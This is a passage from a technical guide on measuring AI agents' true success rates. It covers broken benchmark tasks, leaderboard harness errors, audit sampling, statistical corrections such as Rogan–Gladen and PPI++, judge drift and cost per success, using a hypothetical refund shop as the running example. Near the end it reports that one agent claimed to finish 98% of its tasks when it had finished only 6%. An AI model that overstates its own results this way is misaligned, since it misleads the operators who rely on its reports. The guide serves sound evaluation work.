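3. In parallel with the agents' review, five engineers examined each flagged task. They formed their own view before they could use the filter's analysis, and classed 249 tasks as broken, or 34.1%.

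The two reviews overlapped on the kind of fault in 74% of cases, a figure that doesn't measure agreement on whether a task was broken. They differed most over tests that cover too little of the requested feature and so let incomplete work pass. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents' most common label for 4.1%. Such faults may be harder to spot because the run passes, so there is no error message to investigate.

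OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so neither could find faults that the filter had missed in the others. If one in ten of those 445 tasks were also broken, the engineers' figure would rise from 34% to 40%.

Models can still pass some broken tasks. A model scoring 80.3% fails 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the agents' review classed as broken. Deleting those 200 tasks would remove passes as well as failures, so the score could rise or fall.

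OpenAI's own models compete on these benchmarks, so it has a stake in how people read the scores. Still, the second audit contradicted the company's recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI withdrew after five months.

### Errors in the software around the checker

Even when the task and the check are sound, the score can be wrong if the harness never runs the check or records its result incorrectly. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recalculated published results from their raw logs and found four such errors. Three were in Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and the fourth was in the regrading of old τ²-bench runs.

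The leaderboard tests the same models with a general-purpose agent and with one written for τ-bench's airline tasks. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, the general agent scored 13 percentage points lower. τ-bench grades a run only when the conversation formally ends, and the general agent often sent a closing message that didn't trigger the ending. τ-bench graded only 51% of the general agent's runs, compared with 98% of the specialised agent's, and the harness recorded ungraded runs as failures.

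When Liu graded the ungraded runs by the benchmark's own rule, the general agent's success rate rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and the gap closed. Excluding those runs would also have been wrong, because only about 27% of them passed (0.13/0.49), compared with about 59% of the runs already graded (0.30/0.51).

Much of the gain came from tasks that require no change to the database, where the rule also passes an agent that does nothing. On tasks that do require a change, the rate rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. The 23 newly accepted runs on those tasks all contained the required change, so the leaderboard had recorded real work as failure.

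The software that logs each call to a model can record it twice, once for an outer program and once for the program inside it, and the leaderboard added both records together. The reported cost was exactly double the real cost in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One set of fifty airline tasks was listed at $149.98 but actually cost $74.99. Because the doubling was uneven, it also distorts comparisons. Kapoor and colleagues found a fivefold difference in cost between two models. The true ratio would be 2.5 if only the more expensive model's cost had been doubled, or 10 if only the cheaper one's had.

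**τ-bench's grader can leave its own actions in the agent's log.** To find the correct final state, the grader performs the reference actions in the same simulated environment, which adds them to the same log as the agent's. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools but the log contained the complete correct sequence, so anyone auditing those runs from the log would credit the agent with the grader's actions.

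Maintainers correct their benchmarks' checkers, but leaderboards keep the old scores, so one column may mix scores from several versions of a checker. A τ²-bench release changed the criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks. Regrading 800 old runs under the new criteria changed 77 verdicts and moved models' scores by between −7 and +2.5 points. On telecom tasks, the regrading command misidentified the type of agent in four files and rebuilt the environment without the simulated user's tools, and scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The command issued warnings about individual calls but still printed a score.

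The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced the three leaderboard errors and added notices within five weeks, but the archived numbers are unchanged. The two τ²-bench findings lack that confirmation. Liu's first count of graded runs missed 73, and he had to correct it. His evidence covers only two projects, so it doesn't show how common these errors are elsewhere.

His proposed remedies take little effort. Leaderboard maintainers can print, next to each score, the share of runs that reached the grader. They can also count each model call once, record who performed each action, and name the version of the grader. After a regrade, they can publish every verdict that changed.

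The refund shop's pass rate depends on the share of runs that are graded. If its harness skipped 100 typical requests out of the 1,000 and stored them as failures, the dashboard would show a pass rate of 72% instead of 80%, though neither the agent nor the checker had changed. Testing the checker on its own wouldn't reveal this. The shop has to send its known cases through the whole harness and repeat the test after every software update. Those cases should include a correct refund with an unusual closing message and a run whose price the shop has worked out by hand.

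## Estimating the true success rate from a human audit

The shop used test cases with known answers to find three gaps in its refund checker, but these tests didn't measure how often the agent's mistakes fall into those gaps. To find out, people have to judge real runs by the independent definition of success. Judging all 1,000 refund requests would take the staff a long time, and a well-drawn sample of 200 gives nearly the same answer.

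### Drawing the sample and hiding the verdicts

The shop takes one random sample from its accepted runs and another from its rejected runs. It needs both because false passes occur only among accepted runs and false fails only among rejected ones.

The 200 labels can represent all 1,000 runs because the labelled runs were drawn at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the range of possible success rates without a random draw. If 140 of 200 labelled refunds are right, the success rate could then be anywhere from 14% to 94%, since the other 800 could all be wrong or all be right.

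Two reviewers label each run separately, using the written definition and the evidence it names, such as the payment provider's ledger. They don't see the checker's verdict, since they might defer to it, as some of Rosset and colleagues' annotators may have done. The shop should also shuffle the accepted and rejected runs together, because a reviewer who receives a batch of rejections can guess the verdict.

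Missing evidence can also change reviewers' labels. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, removing the screenshots changed 12 of one model reviewer's verdicts and 13 of another's. The number of wrongly rejected runs detected fell from 14 to 8 for the first reviewer and from 10 to 6 for the second.

The shop also needs a rule for disagreements. In *GameEngineBench*, experts agreed on 27 of 30 overlapping verdicts and settled the other three by discussion. Discussion is quick, but the more senior person may prevail. Having a third reviewer decide without seeing the first two labels avoids that.

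*Back to Basics* (2026) describes an audit of this kind for web agents. The researchers used the verdicts of two automatic graders to choose 120 of 3,759 runs, and a labeller who saw neither verdict judged them from screenshots and logs. Half of the 120 were deliberately chosen from runs that only one grader had passed. Sampling disagreements heavily finds more errors per hour of reviewing, but the labelled runs do not represent the whole set, so any overall rate has to correct for how they were chosen.

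### From 200 labels to a success rate

Suppose the shop labels 100 accepted and 100 rejected refunds. On average, the reviewers will find that about 17 of the accepted ones are wrong and 17 or 18 of the rejected ones are right. Weighting each group by its share of all requests gives:

0.8 × 0.831 + 0.2 × 0.175 = 0.70

Counting the right refunds in the sample without weighting would give a success rate of 50%, because rejections make up half the sample but only a fifth of all requests. The checker's error rates need the same weighting, which raises its sensitivity s from 0.83 to 0.665/0.70 = 0.95 and its false-pass rate β from 0.17 to 0.135/0.30 = 0.45.

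A different 200 runs would give a slightly different estimate. The variance of the estimate is the sum over the two groups of w²r(1 − r)/n, where w is the group's share of all requests, r the share of it that is right and n the number of labels:

0.8² × 0.831 × 0.169 / 100 + 0.2² × 0.175 × 0.825 / 100 ≈ 0.00096

The square root is 0.031, and 1.96 times that gives a 95% margin of about 6 percentage points. An interval extending that far on either side of the estimate would contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such audits.

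The accepted group contributes 94% of the variance, so it should get more of the labels. Splitting the 200 labels into 160 accepted and 40 rejected matches the groups' shares of all requests and cuts the margin to about 5 points. This is almost exactly the split that minimises the variance, known as Neyman allocation, which gives each group labels in proportion to w√(r(1 − r)). The checker is wrong about 17% of the time in both groups, so the square root is about the same for each and the best split depends almost entirely on w, the group's share of requests.

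An equal split still makes sense for a team that mainly wants to repair its checker. With 100 labelled rejections, the team can estimate the share that were wrong to within about 7 percentage points; with 40, only to within about 12.

Choi and colleagues measured how much a bad split of labels between groups increases error, using MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence, drew samples of 200 and repeated the draw 5,000 times. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of labels, and 2.46 when the number was proportional to group size. The usual formula gives a typical error of about 2.8 points for a simple random sample of 200. Splitting the labels equally was therefore worse than not grouping at all, because it used too many labels on small groups.

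Stated confidence doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. On MMMU-Pro, a similar benchmark with images, all eight models were overconfident, one by almost 60 points on average. An audit uses confidence only to sort answers into groups, and people decide which answers are right. The shop could likewise subdivide its accepted refunds by the agent's confidence or by method of payment.

To get the margin down to 3 points, the shop would need about 600 labels. If it only wants the success rate for these 1,000 requests, and not for future ones, about 380 are enough, because it then has to estimate only the outcomes of the unlabeled requests.

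### Correcting the pass rate with known error rates

Next month the shop will have a new pass rate and, unless it repeats the audit, no new labels. It can still estimate the true success rate p if s and β have stayed the same. As before, the pass rate a is:

a = sp + β(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

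p = (a − β) / (s − β)

For a pass rate of 80%, the formula gives (0.80 − 0.45)/(0.95 − 0.45) = 0.70. Applying the formula to the month of the audit would add no information, because s and β come from the same labels that already gave 70%.

The difference s − β, which statisticians call Youden's J, measures how well the checker separates right work from wrong. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, use it at Meta to track the quality of their own model judges. If s and β are stable, the pass rate changes by s − β times the change in the true success rate. When the refund agent improves by ten points, the dashboard therefore shows an improvement of only five.

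The correction reverses this shrinkage by dividing by s − β, which also multiplies any error in the pass rate by 1/(s − β) = 2. An error in s is multiplied by p/(s − β) = 1.4, and an error in β by (1 − p)/(s − β) = 0.6. If the audit put s at 0.90 instead of 0.95, the estimate would rise from 70% to 78%. If it put β at 0.50 instead of 0.45, the estimate would fall to 67%. For an agent that usually succeeds, auditors therefore need to measure the share of good work that the checker rejects more carefully than the share of bad work it accepts.

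The correction becomes more sensitive to errors in the estimate of β as s and β approach each other. With a weak checker that has s = 0.85 and β = 0.75, an agent with a 70% success rate has a pass rate of 82%. The corrected success rate is 80% if the audit estimate of β is 0.70, 40% if it is 0.80, and negative if it is 0.83. When s equals β, the formula divides by zero.

Choi and colleagues give the approximate variance when the auditors have estimated s from n₁ right runs and β from n₀ wrong ones, and the checker has graded M runs:

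variance ≈ [a(1 − a)/M + p²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − p)²β(1 − β)/n₀] / (s − β)²

If last month's audit was a plain random sample with 140 right refunds and 60 wrong ones, the corrected estimate for this month's 1,000 requests has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Grading a million more requests automatically would only reduce it to about 9, because extra automatic verdicts don't improve the estimates of s and β.

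### Prediction-powered inference

If the shop does label some of this month's runs, it can use the checker differently. *Prediction-powered inference* starts from the human labels and uses the checker's verdicts to adjust for an unlucky sample. The version called PPI++ is:

estimate = share right among labelled runs + λ × (pass rate among unlabelled runs − pass rate among labelled runs)

Suppose the shop draws 200 requests at random and finds 135 right, or 67.5%. The checker accepted 76% of these 200 but 81% of the other 800, so the sample probably contains too many failures. λ sets how much of that 5-point gap to add to the estimate. For the refund checker, the value that minimises the estimate's variance is about 0.53, so the estimate rises by 0.53 × 5 points to about 70%.

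As the checker gets worse, the best λ approaches zero, and the estimate approaches one based only on the human labels. In the Rogan–Gladen correction, by contrast, the multiplier grows as the checker gets worse.

The table compares the methods for the refund checker, each using 200 human labels. The margins for the two split samples are slightly wider than before because they now account for random variation in which requests arrived that month.

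| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Plain random sample, ignoring the checker | 6.4 points |
| 100 accepted and 100 rejected | 6.3 points |
| 160 accepted and 40 rejected | 5.5 points |
| Plain random sample with PPI++ | 5.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, with s and β from an earlier sample | about 10 points |

PPI++ matches the 160/40 split because both use the checker's verdicts in the same way, PPI++ after the labelling and the split before it. The original form of prediction-powered inference fixes λ at 1, which gives this checker's verdicts too much weight. Its margin is 6.2 points, hardly better than the margin without the checker.

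Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this ranking holds generally in large samples if the labelled runs are a random sample of the set being evaluated. PPI++ has the smallest variance, followed by the original form and then Rogan–Gladen. In simulations where the judge was right only 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

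The researchers also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges, predicting people's choices for three pairs of models, and the researchers treated a random 10% of the human votes as known. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide, and those from Rogan–Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide. The judges' uncorrected verdicts did worst, and in several cases their intervals never contained the true win rate.

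But 10% of the votes was only 41 to 49 per pair, and those votes alone would have given an interval at most about 26 points wide. So PPI++ did far better than the alternatives in the test, but with such weak judges and so few labels, it probably added nothing to the human votes.

Other methods aim to get more from a few labels. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate p, s and β together, restricting s and β to ranges that are plausible given the labels. Their average squared error was up to 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods, and up to 30% lower when they also grouped cases by the judge's confidence. These reductions correspond to margins of error about 5% and 16% narrower. The gains were largest when labels were scarce, but a shop with 200 labels still has little reason to risk the bias that wrong ranges introduce.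 In the simplified case that Shen and colleagues analyse, which uses fixed values instead of ranges, more data never removes this bias.

PPI++ or a split sample is therefore the better choice whenever the shop can label runs from the agent it is evaluating. When it can't, Rogan–Gladen is useful, but only if s and β are far apart and still hold for that agent.

### Error rates borrowed from another agent

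The error rates often don't hold for a different agent. A more capable agent tends to make subtler mistakes, so β can rise with ability, as Rajput and colleagues found for mathematics problems. Suppose the shop tries a new agent that gets 680 of 1,000 refunds right but makes mistakes that are harder to spot, so β is 0.60. Its pass rate is 84%. Correcting with the old agent's β gives a success rate of 78%, so the new agent looks eight points better than the old one when it is two points worse.

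In general, if an evaluator measures s and β on agent B and uses them for agent A, the estimate for A is off by:

[p(s_A − s_B) + (1 − p)(β_A − β_B)] / (s_B − β_B)

where p is A's true success rate. A weak checker magnifies even a small difference between the agents.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data, comparing two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro questions. Two judge models each read the answers' reasoning, with the final choice removed, and decided whether it led to the right answer. Fiedler measured each judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models.

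In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 13 points behind, and the corrected comparison put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. The correction increased the error because the judge had accepted 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's.

Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval was more than 100 points wide because the judge's s − β for Gemma was only 0.09. PPI++, with labels from both models, correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 15 points, and its interval narrowly failed to include the true difference.

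Fiedler recommends reporting s − β for each model, with an interval, and checking whether the models differ. A clear difference rules out using the same error rates for both models, but sharing them can still be unsafe when no clear difference appears. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference in s − β could have been due to chance. Yet with Mistral Large as the judge, the correction using shared error rates put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

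Evaluators also can't avoid the problem by sharing labels between models within PPI++. Fiedler shows that PPI++ remains unbiased with another model's labels only if λ equals 1/(s − β), which turns it into the Rogan–Gladen correction.

His evidence comes from four subjects, two small models and two judges that saw incomplete answers. The error rates of a program that reads a ledger may vary less between agents. The shop can check this by labelling some of the new agent's runs, but it can then use those labels in PPI++ and no longer needs the old rates.

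### When a checker saves human labels

Labels spent on measuring a checker could instead measure the agent directly. Choi and colleagues worked out which use is more efficient. They compared the labels needed for a plain random audit with those needed to measure s and β well enough for an equally precise Rogan–Gladen estimate. A ratio above 1 means that the judge saves labels:

ratio = p(1 − p)(s − β)² / [p√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − p)√(β(1 − β))]²

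Eight models each judged the answers of the other seven, which made 56 pairings on each benchmark. The ratio was above 1 for only 6 pairings on MMLU-Pro and for none on MMMU-Pro.

The best pairing was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, with a ratio of 1.45. Claude Sonnet 5 judging GPT-5.5 had a ratio of 0.25, although 84% of its verdicts were correct. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right about 81% of the time. A judge has to catch wrong answers to save labels, and strong models give fewer of them.

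For the refund checker, the ratio is about 0.58. The shop would need roughly 350 labels to measure the checker in order to replace 200 labels on the agent. With s at 0.95, β would have to fall from 0.45 to about 0.31 before the checker saved any labels.

The judge can cost more to run than it saves. For the six favourable pairings, the judge was cheaper overall only if a human label cost more than a threshold, which ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55.

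The comparison already favours the judge because it assumes that evaluators can choose how many right and wrong answers to label. Evaluators learn which answers are right only by labelling them, and the comparison leaves out that extra work.

The result applies only when evaluators calibrate a judge and then rely on it to measure the agent. A judge that fails this test can still improve a direct audit. With PPI++, 200 labels plus the refund checker are as informative as about 270 labels alone, despite a ratio of 0.58. So for 50 of the 56 pairings, Choi and colleagues' study shows that using the judge in place of direct labelling saved no labels, not that the judge was useless.

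### When reviewers are wrong

All these calculations assume that the reviewers are right. Choi and colleagues show that if reviewers accept a share s_H of correct runs and a share β_H of incorrect runs, an audit estimates s_H p + β_H(1 − p) instead of p.

If the shop's reviewers accept 98% of correct refunds and 20% of wrong ones, they will estimate the agent's success rate at 74.6% when it is really 70%. Strict reviewers will underestimate it. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of patches that their projects had already merged. Reviewers who accepted 68% of correct refunds and no wrong ones would estimate the refund agent's success rate at 48%. Labelling more runs would reduce the margin of error but would not correct either bias.

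The Rogan–Gladen formula can also correct for reviewers' errors. For the lenient reviewers, it gives an estimated success rate of (0.746 − 0.20)/(0.98 − 0.20) = 0.70. But the shop has to know the reviewers' error rates, which means having its top experts carefully determine the right answer for some runs. Without such runs or repeated labels, no calculation can separate the reviewers' errors from the agent's.

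In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, two groups of reviewers judged the same 104 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures. They agreed on 85.6% of the verdicts, but one group blamed the checker or the task for 20.2% of the failures and the other for 13.5%. A gap of that size would move the shop's overall estimate by only 1.3 percentage points if it occurred among the rejected refunds, which are a fifth of the total, but by more than 5 points among the accepted ones.

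Agreement between reviewers is also an unreliable guide to accuracy. Luo and Gao point out that agreement can fall while the labels improve. Reviewers who mark almost every run as sound agree nearly all the time, and they begin to disagree when some of them learn to spot the rarer faults.

Mistakes that reviewers share with the checker are harder to detect. If both look only at the shop's own order page, both will miss a duplicate payment that appears in the ledger. Luo and Gao compare independent human and automatic labels and use the disagreements to correct labels, rewrite guidelines or improve the judge. Re-examining only the disagreements would leave shared mistakes uncorrected and make the checker look more accurate after every round, so the shop should also send its third reviewer a random sample of the cases where the reviewers and checker agree.

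### What a clean sample proves

With a better checker, an audit might find no false passes. If a share f of the accepted runs were wrong, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n would be (1 − f)ⁿ. For n = 100, this chance falls to 5% when f is about 3%. So even if an audit of 100 accepted refunds finds no errors, about 3% of the shop's 800 accepted refunds, or more than 20, could still be wrong.

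The limit is approximately 3/n. The shop would need about 300 clean labels to bring it down to 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%, which is more refunds than the agent handles in the example. If reviewers notice only 80% of wrong refunds, the limit for a clean sample of 100 rises from 3% to 3.7%.

The limit on β is looser, because β is a share of the failures. If 24 of the accepted refunds were wrong and the checker had rejected another 165 wrong ones, β would be 24/189, or 13%. A clean sample of this size therefore can't confirm that the checker lets through only 1% of failures.

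### When to audit again

An audit describes the agent, the checker and the tasks at the time of the sample. Luo and Gao recommend measuring the error rates again after any change to the product, its traffic, the labelling guideline, how people produce reference labels, the judge's prompt or the model behind it.

A change in traffic is the easiest to overlook, because it can happen without any change to the software. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term *judge drift* when a fixed judge agrees less with people as the stream of cases changes. The refund checker accepts all wrongly approved late returns, so if their number doubled from 50 to 100 after Christmas and nothing else changed, β would rise from 0.45 to 185/350, or 0.53.

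A rolling sample can catch this. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a weekly human review of about 300 texts, grouped by the judge's decision and weighted towards newer items. During a large online trial, the judge's scores stayed within the range of the human reviewers' scores every week. The reviewers still found faults that the agreement scores would not have shown, including gaps in the rubric.

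To handle changes to the checker, evaluators also need a fixed set of runs with settled human labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends running the judge on such a set whenever the provider, model version or settings change, and at regular intervals, such as quarterly.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses a fixed set to find out why a score has fallen. The agent can't affect the old runs, so if the judge now scores them differently, the judge must have changed. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 trials and never attributed it to the system. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 trials. A fixed set can't reveal a change in the traffic, because its cases never change, so the shop also needs the rolling sample.

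Frequent checks also cause false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on fresh data every week, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Li repeated a standard test on a moving window as each new result arrived, which is a common practice, and the test raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

His alternative works like a series of bets against the claim that the judge is unchanged. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it up or down after each result. If nothing has changed, the stake is not expected to grow, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the results are checked. Tracking several criteria at once requires a threshold higher than 20.

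The shop could label 40 requests a week, 32 accepted and 8 rejected, for a total of 200 labels every five weeks. After a change to the agent, the checker or the returns policy, it should set aside the older labels and draw a fresh 200. Even then it will miss small changes, because the difference between two audits of this size has a margin of error of more than 7 points. The shop could easily mistake a 5-point fall in the success rate for chance variation.

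## Cost per successful task

With an audited success rate, the shop can calculate what a correct refund costs. Suppose each run costs $0.50 in model and tool fees, so the 1,000 requests cost $500. That is $0.625 for each of the 800 runs that the checker accepted, but $0.71 for each of the 700 true successes. If the success rate comes from a 200-label audit with a margin of 5.5 points, the cost per true success could be from $0.66 to $0.78.

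Dividing cost by the pass rate can also make a worse agent look cheaper. Suppose the weaker agent described earlier, with 300 true successes and 600 accepted runs, costs $0.25 a run. It costs $0.42 per accepted run, a third less than the first agent, but $0.83 per true success, which is more than the first agent costs.

### Where the formula comes from

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, derive the cost per success from repeated attempts at one problem. Let C be the average cost of an attempt and R the probability that it succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the first success comes on attempt k with probability (1 − R)^(k−1) × R, and the average value of k is 1/R. The expected cost of getting one success is therefore:

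cost per success = C / R

For the refund agent, this is about 1.43 attempts at $0.50 each, or $0.71.

The same ratio also describes past spending, as total cost divided by total successes. This requires no assumption about independence. The assumption matters when someone uses the ratio to predict the cost of retrying a particular task until it succeeds, and most of the formula's pitfalls come from such predictions.

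Erol and colleagues credit *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) with arguing that evaluators should compare actual dollar costs and allow for random variation between runs. They add a comparison with a human expert. For each problem, they take the cheapest option, either a model at C/R or an expert at the going rate, and then average these costs over all problems.

One test of this method used 16 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Paying a person for six minutes at $20.59 an hour cost $2.06 a task. Giving each task to GPT-4o or a person, whichever was cheaper, lowered the average to $1.22, and with nine models to choose from it fell to $0.73. These are best cases, because a shop doesn't know in advance which option will be cheapest for a given request.

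### Tasks the agent never solves

If an agent never succeeds, R is zero and its cost per success, C/R, is infinite. An average over many tasks won't show this. *Efficient Agents* (2025), by a team at the phone maker OPPO, applied the formula to GAIA, a set of research questions at three levels of difficulty. The small model Qwen3-30B-A3B cost $0.13 per success overall, compared with $3.54 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But Qwen solved none of the level 3 questions, so its cost there was infinite. Claude's cost rose from $1.69 at level 1 to $9.04 at level 3.

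Refunds vary in difficulty too. Suppose again that 750 of the requests are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and 250 are awkward, with a 10% chance. The overall cost per success is still $0.71, but it is $0.56 for the easy requests and $5.00 for the awkward ones. If staff can handle a request for $4, the shop should not send the awkward ones to the agent.

The two kinds of average also measure different things. A shop that wanted every request solved, and could tell when an attempt had succeeded, would have to keep retrying the difficult requests. It would pay an average of $1.67 per request, more than twice the $0.71.

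In Erol and colleagues' results, which of two models is cheaper depends on how cost is averaged. Llama-3.1-8B got 12.5% of the 2024 AIME problems (a mathematics competition) right at about $0.0002 an attempt, while o3-mini got 77% right at about $0.02. Dividing average cost by average accuracy makes Llama more than ten times cheaper per success. When cost is calculated problem by problem, with a person as the fallback, the average is $15.33 with Llama and $2.03 with o3-mini, because people have to solve most of the problems when Llama is used.

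The problem-by-problem method needs more data. Erol and colleagues ran each model eight times per problem in their main experiments. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 66% chance of failing all eight runs. Its estimated cost per success on that problem would then be infinite, when the true cost is 20 times the price of an attempt.

### When another attempt doesn't help

The prediction that a success takes 1/R attempts is badly wrong when an agent keeps failing the same tasks. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured how often this happens. They built Thinkingbox, a test environment in which agents serve simulated customers and employees, and ran each of 18 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks in retail, hotel booking, car insurance and staff support. A run succeeds if the final database exactly matches the expected one and, for a few tasks, the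 closing message also meets certain requirements.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of its runs, so the formula gives 1.7 attempts per success. But it solved 231 tasks every time and never solved 147 others. If an operator with a perfect checker retried each task until it passed, up to 20 times, the paper's counts imply more than nine attempts per solved task. About 86% of the attempts would be on the 147 tasks that Astra never solves.

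Most of those 147 tasks are solvable, since Kimi-K3 failed all 20 runs on only 31 tasks. After a few failures, switching models is probably a better use of money than trying the same model again. Some failures may also come from flaws in the test, because the model playing the customer sometimes made claims that neither its instructions nor the conversation supported. Two judge models flagged 6% of its turns for this, though human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they examined.

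Retrying also depends on someone noticing that a run failed. Li, Ko and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 67% of them, the agent changed something in the system, its last tool call returned no explicit error, and it closed the conversation normally. An operator who retried only the runs that looked wrong would not retry any of these.

The refund checker detects 55% of failures. If the shop retries every request until the checker accepts the result, and the requests are equally hard and the errors independent, each correct refund costs C/(ps), where s is the checker's sensitivity. The cost is $0.75 instead of $0.71 because the checker rejects one correct refund in 20. The larger problem is still that 17% of accepted refunds are wrong.

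Paying for several attempts in parallel has not been good value either. Erol and colleagues tried majority voting, in which a model answers three or four times and the most common answer wins, and found no saving on any of six sets of problems. The OPPO team had GPT-4.1 propose four possible actions at each step and GPT-4o pick the best. Accuracy on GAIA rose from 53.3% to 53.9%, a gain of one correct answer, while the cost per success rose from $0.98 to $1.28.

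### Cost per task solved every time

A shop that wants an agent to handle some kinds of request entirely on its own needs to know which kinds the agent always gets right. Claude Opus 5 had the highest single-run success rate on Thinkingbox, at 66.5%, but only 47.5% of the tasks were ones it solved in every one of 20 runs. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single-run success and second on the share of tasks solved in all 20 runs.

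The ranking by cost also changes. The table compares six models by token use, calculated from the paper's average tokens per turn and turns per run in each kind of business. The last column divides tokens per run by the share of tasks solved all 20 times.

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Tasks solved all 20 times | Tokens per run | Tokens per success | Tokens per task always solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
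| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 146,000 | 224,000 | 580,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 20.1% | 162,000 | 273,000 | 804,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 16.2% | 223,000 | 360,000 | 1,380,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 225,000 | 385,000 | 493,000 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 245,000 | 428,000 | 1,830,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 394,000 | 592,000 | 828,000 |

GPT-5.4 uses the fewest tokens per success, and Astra uses the fewest per task that it always solves. Opus 5 uses the most tokens per success of the six, but it uses far fewer than Kimi-K3 per always-solved task.

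Token counts only roughly indicate cost, since providers charge different prices per token and often discount repeated input. If Astra's tokens cost 18% more on average than GPT-5.4's, Astra would lose its lead in the last column.

The third column counts only tasks solved in all 20 attempts. Li, Ko and colleagues report somewhat higher pass^20 figures for most models because their formula gives partial credit. A task solved 19 times out of 20 counts as 0.95²⁰, or about a third of a task solved all 20 times. Partial credit raises GPT-5.4's score from 25.2% to 30.6%.

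### What failed runs cost

An average cost per run hides the difference in cost between successful and failed runs. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026) had agents install fault-finding tools, such as programs that feed software many test inputs, and run them on open-source projects. They tested four agents with four models on 35 combinations of tool and project, and stopped any run that reached 120 steps, five hours or $2. Failed runs took 2.77 times as many steps as successful ones, lasted 4.07 times as long and cost 1.27 times as much.

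Those ratios don't show what a shop would save by preventing failures. Difficult tasks take longer and fail more often, so a success on the same task might have been expensive too. The money ratio may be low partly because the cheapest model, GPT-5-nano, had the lowest average success rate, and partly because the $2 limit cut off the most expensive runs.

If successful runs cost c₁ on average and failed runs c₀, then with a success rate p:

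cost per success = c₁ + c₀(1 − p)/p

Suppose the refund agent's failures also cost 1.27 times as much as its successes. If the average run costs $0.50, a successful run costs about $0.46 and a failed one about $0.59. Someone who estimated the agent's cost from a few successful demonstrations would expect to pay $0.46 per correct refund instead of $0.71.

Bouzenia and colleagues also tested their agent with one component removed at a time, showing how a component can raise the cost per run but lower the cost per success. The full agent, running on DeepSeek-V3.2, cost $0.34 per task and succeeded on 89% of tasks by manual inspection, or $0.38 per success. One component is a judge model that examines the agent's evidence and sends the agent back if the evidence is weak. Without the judge, the cost per task fell to $0.31, but the success rate fell to 69% and the cost per success rose to $0.45.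 Giving the agent raw tool output instead of condensed logs raised the cost per success to $0.73. Each version ran only once on the 35 tasks, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

A cheap model can lose its price advantage in the same way. GPT-5-nano had the lowest price per token of the four models, but its runs averaged 144 minutes, compared with 36 for Gemini-3-Flash.

Counting agents' own claims of success distorts the cost per success more than any of this. One of the simpler agents, running on GPT-5-mini, claimed to have finished 98% of the tasks, but the researchers confirmed that it had finished only 6% of them. Dividing its total cost by the number of claimed successes would make the cost per success look about 16 times lower than it was.

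### Staff time and the price of a wrong refund

C/R counts only the cost of the attempt when an attempt fails. Erol and colleagues point out that a useless system can therefore get the best score. On four-option multiple-choice questions, a very cheap model that guesses at random needs only four attempts per right answer on average. By their estimate, guessing would cost $0.0002 per success on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the best real model, with a person as the fallback, cost $8.07. But guessing also produces an average of three wrong answers for each right one, so if a wrong answer does L dollars of harm, guessing costs an extra 3L dollars per success.

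The refund shop has similar costs to add. Each check costs $0.05, and staff finish each of the 200 rejected requests for $4. Suppose they get all 200 right and notice the 35 refunds that were already correct, so those customers aren't paid twice. The 135 false passes remain wrong, and each costs the shop $20.

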